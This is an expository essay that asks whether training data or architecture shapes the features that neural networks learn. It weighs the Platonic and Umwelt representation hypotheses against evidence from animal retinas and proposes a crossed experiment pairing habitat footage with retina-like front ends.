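### Three claims about data

- **Data affect features.** If the data change and everything else stays the same, the features change.
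- **Shared data are enough for shared features.** Networks that train on the same data develop the same features, whatever else differs between them.
- **Architecture does not matter.** If the architecture changes and everything else stays the same, the features stay the same.

If shared data are enough to give networks the same features, architecture cannot matter. But finding that architecture doesn't matter would not show that shared data are enough, because the objective could still have a large effect, as it did in Guth and Ménard's experiment with random labels.

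Sensory differences between animals from different habitats are evidence that data affect features if other factors are roughly the same. The day-active and nocturnal mice come fairly close to meeting this condition, since they share nearly all their cell types.

But such differences don't show that shared data are enough to produce the same code. If a mouse in a field and a zebrafish in a stream have different codes, it doesn't follow that a frog in that stream would have the zebrafish's code. To support that claim, we would need to see very different animals converge in the same habitat. Whales and seals both lost their short-wavelength cones in the sea, but their ancestors had the same two cone types, so they were already fairly similar. Dolphins and fish are less alike, and their retinas differ even in the same water.

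To test whether architecture matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the input fixed. They can do this in networks but almost never in animals, because a different eye also receives a different image. When Lindsey and colleagues narrowed a network's bottleneck, round receptive fields replaced edge filters. This one case refutes the general claim that architecture does not matter, though architecture could still matter little among commonly used designs.

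*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that if representations converge on one form, methods for interpreting one model should transfer more easily to others. If they converge only when data, architecture and objective all match, researchers may have to start again with each new kind of model.

### An invented example

The scores in this table are invented. They show how similar the features of two networks might be, where 1 means identical.

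| | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Same data** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Different data** | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Changing only the data lowers the score by 0.40, and changing only the architecture lowers it by 0.10. With all four scores, a researcher could fairly conclude that data matter more.

Now suppose the researcher has only the two diagonal scores, 0.90 when both data and architecture match and 0.40 when neither does. These scores would be the same if the other two swapped places, but architecture would then account for most of the difference. The missing scores could also both be 0.45. Features would then be similar only when data and architecture both matched, and the difference couldn't be attributed to either one alone.

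In most comparisons between species, habitat and type of eye vary together. Two zebrafish share both, while a zebrafish and a mouse share neither. The rodent comparison is roughly equivalent to training the same architecture on different data, and the comparison of dolphins and fish is roughly equivalent to training different architectures on the same data.

Even a complete table needs scores for untrained networks as a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, and concludes that shared architecture accounts for a substantial part of convergence. That conclusion may be too strong, because training could replace the initial similarity with a new one, as it seems to have done in the vision models that Mahner and colleagues compared. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one may therefore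 not isolate the effect of data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the world that produces them is outside the cave.

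The claim is that networks whose data come from the same world will develop shared features, even if they share no data. *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that if models converge after training on the same data set, they may only have learned its quirks. Convergence across different data sets is better evidence that models have learned about the world.

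Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit every task.
- If one representation is best, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

In their comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that performed well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

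They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together. After enough training, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose snow and sledges each make up 1 percent of observations. By chance they would occur together 0.01 percent of the time. If they actually do so 0.5 percent of the time, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, the ratio is the same for pictures as for text. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same similarities.

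The proof requires that different events always produce different observations. Eyes do not meet this condition, because lights of different colours can produce the same signal in a cone. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover observations that lose information. They suggest that two representations can then align only up to a limit set by the information they share. If so, a retina with two cone types could not fully converge with one that has four, even in the same stream.

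"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" restricts its claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. A frog's retina, which serves a few behaviours, arguably falls outside it. If specialised eyes do fall outside the hypothesis, differences between species do not refute it, but similarities between those eyes cannot be strong evidence for it either.

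### Replies about how to measure convergence

Huh and colleagues measured the share of nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model have in common for the same captioned pictures. More capable language models scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is a strong match.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures. With ten neighbours per item, the agreement score fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.008 in one of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model's closest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion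 to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of collection size. Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of the small collection but less than a millionth of the large one, so the two tests compare the models at very different levels of detail.

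Shi and colleagues also question the correction by Gröger and colleagues that removed most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items. Applying the correction to the best match among many layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not reverse the trend. So it is still unclear whether models converge on the overall arrangement as well as on nearest neighbours.

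*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons changed two things at once, both whether they looked at nearby or distant items and whether they compared relationships or exact distances. It looked for shared relationships across the whole collection using minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the comparison of nearby items.

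Whether two retinas share a code also depends on the level of description. Mice, for example, have counterparts of the primate midget cells, but with much larger receptive fields, so a researcher could call the two codes the same or different.

Some objections are philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the modest claim that models learn a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but argues that representations cannot converge on the proposed endpoint, because it is not a representation. Neither objection changes the measurements, and the comparison with animals needs only the modest claim.

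### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red light. Bosch and colleagues propose that representations align because systems develop under overlapping constraints, not because they are all approaching one best model of the world. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, training data and objective.

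Bosch and colleagues cite differences between species as evidence against strong universality. Many of these differences are systematic and useful, such as the neurons that help the Bogong moth navigate by the stars. If every capable system approached the same representation, the remaining differences should look like errors or noise.

They add that species from overlapping environments still differ, so the statistics of the environment cannot be the whole explanation. This counts against both the Platonic hypothesis and the claim that shared data are enough to produce the same features. It is therefore a misreading to cite the Umwelt hypothesis as showing that data matter instead of architecture.

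They argue that networks converge because researchers have sampled a narrow, human-centred range. People take the training photographs, name the categories and choose tasks useful to people. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their 162 vision models. They also found that further training to match human judgments of similarity had made eight of nine models more universal. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts this if the "universal" dimensions are partly human ones.

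But Mahner and colleagues suggest instead that these dimensions reflect the visual world itself. Their evidence is that models with more of these dimensions also better predict activity in macaque brains. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, since macaques are our relatives and have similar eyes. A comparison with an animal whose eyes and behaviour are very different would be more informative.

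A defender of the Platonic view could reply that animals differ because their brains are small and specialised, and that the differences would shrink with more capacity and experience. Bosch and colleagues think a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not develop human representations, because its other constraints would remain. Neither side can test this on bees, but researchers could run a similar test on networks of increasing size.

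The weakness of the Umwelt hypothesis is that it allows so many constraints that a researcher can attribute almost any similarity to overlapping constraints and almost any difference to one that did not match. To make it testable, researchers would have to measure the constraints first and then predict which systems will be alike. Bosch and colleagues recommend a similar approach, training models with more varied data, architectures and objectives and finding where alignment breaks down.

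Researchers also disagree about which evidence deserves more attention. Phillip Isola, the Platonic paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that shared features have more explanatory power than differences. Alexei Efros, who worked on the larger picture test and has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks the differences reveal more. To answer the narrower question of whether data or architecture is responsible, researchers need both similarities that survive a change in one factor and differences that appear when only one factor changes.

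### Where evolution and training differ

Natural selection favors traits that help animals survive and reproduce, while a network's objective may be to predict the next word or name an object. A defender of the argument can answer that the two processes are mathematically related. *Paleoinspired Vision* cites work showing that, as mutations become very small, a form of mutation and selection becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Mutations occur in every direction, but those that reduce the error survive more often, so on average the population changes in the same direction.

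This answer covers only the process, and only when the steps are small. The duplication of an opsin gene in primates, for example, was a large step. The two goals also still differ, which weakens any inference about features that depend on a particular objective. That difference matters less for the claim that data affect features, because a system fitted to its surroundings should depend on them whatever its goal.

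An animal inherits most of its retinal wiring, whereas a network's weights usually start at random. Related species are more like two copies of one trained network, each given further training on different data. The copies could remain alike because of their shared start, even if the new data had nothing in common. So similarity between related species is weak evidence that shared data produce shared features. A defender of the argument can instead cite animals whose eyes evolved separately, such as flies and zebrafish, which both have colour channels that match the light where they live.

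Inheritance makes *differences* between close relatives more convincing, because whatever caused them had to overcome a shared start.

**Receptors filter the input.** Animals with different receptors receive different signals even when they are side by side, whereas two networks can train on identical files. This makes animal comparisons a weaker test of whether shared data are enough to produce the same code. Dolphins and fish may have different retinas because their receptors deliver different input, not because the same input led to different codes. A defender of the argument can define the data as the signals that leave the photoreceptors, which researchers can estimate with suitable cameras. That makes the test fairer, but it counts the effects of the animal's inherited receptors as data. Networks have a milder version of the problem because resizing images or splitting text into pieces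 also changes the input before training, but researchers can keep those steps the same across networks.

**Habitat and body change together.** This is the most serious problem for attributing a difference in sensory coding to input statistics. A lineage that moves from forest to grassland meets new scenes, predators and food, and its eyes may grow. Studying more species doesn't help if all these things change together in each one. Comparisons within one eye, such as the change in mouse receptive fields from ground to sky, keep the body the same. But the sky is both brighter and more dangerous than the ground, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of brightness from that of danger.

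### Crossing habitats with eyes

A network experiment could separate the effects of habitat from those of retinal structure, which vary together in animals. Researchers would film a field from a mouse's height, a stream from a zebrafish's position, and a forest canopy from a monkey's perch. They would then build three retina-like front ends, each with the receptors, layout and number of output channels of one of these animals, and train a separate network on each of the nine combinations of front end and footage.

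The cameras would have to record the full spectrum, including ultraviolet, so that the mouse's front end could process the zebrafish's stream. Shi and colleagues note that the amount of data, the objective, the class of model and the training procedure can also affect the result, so these should be identical, as should the layers after the front end.

The nine combinations of footage and front end give 36 pairs of networks to compare. Nine pairs share footage, nine share a front end, and 18 share neither. Training each combination several times from different random weights would show how similar two networks can be when they share both.

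Researchers have already built parts of this experiment. *Paleoinspired Vision* puts a layer of simulated opsins in front of a network and lets training shift each opsin's peak sensitivity by at most 0.5 nanometres per pass through the data. To imitate the nocturnal ancestors of mammals, the researchers dimmed the images and trained the network to label the regions in them. With two opsins, the peaks moved from 620 and 375 nanometres to 548 and 433, close to the range in living mammals. The two-opsin network's regions overlapped the correct ones by 30.5 percent on average, compared with 26.3 percent for a network with four opsins. The study shows how to let receptors adapt to light and a task, but it did not test several kinds of eye in each of several habitats.

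Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if Eye...?*, evolved eyes in simulated agents. According to the project's page, MIT's *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence (ACI)*, agents that had to navigate evolved compound eyes, while agents that had to tell objects apart evolved camera-like ones. Since the task can change the eye this much, the crossed experiment should repeat every combination with at least two objectives, such as reconstructing the scene and finding prey. Recorded footage also fixes where the eye points, a problem that simulated agents avoid.

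*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the input used to test it. Two networks might represent forest scenes similarly but streams differently, so researchers should report the scores for each habitat separately. The habitats may also be too alike. Simon and colleagues note that many collections of images share the same broad statistics, including the steep fall in power towards fine detail. Researchers could test whether this fall accounts for features that appear in all three habitats by adding footage with it removed.

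The table shows what each view predicts about similarity.

| View | Same footage, different front end | Different footage, same front end | Neither shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data are enough | High | Depends on how alike the footage is | Depends on how alike the footage is |
| Architecture determines features | Low | High | Low |
| Platonic hypothesis | Rises with network size and number of tasks | Rises with both | Rises with both |
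| Umwelt hypothesis | Partial, even in large networks | Partial, even in large networks | Lowest, even in large networks |

An experiment on small networks alone could not distinguish the Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses, because both allow small networks to differ. The researchers would have to repeat it at several network sizes and see whether the differences shrink as the networks grow.

A low score for networks with different front ends could still result from either lost information or the wiring. The mouse's front end discards some colour information, and no later layer can recover it. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing front ends that carry the same information in different forms. One would send the red and green cone signals separately, and the other would send their sum and their difference. Without noise, later layers could convert either form into the other. If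 the networks still developed different features, the cause would be the wiring.
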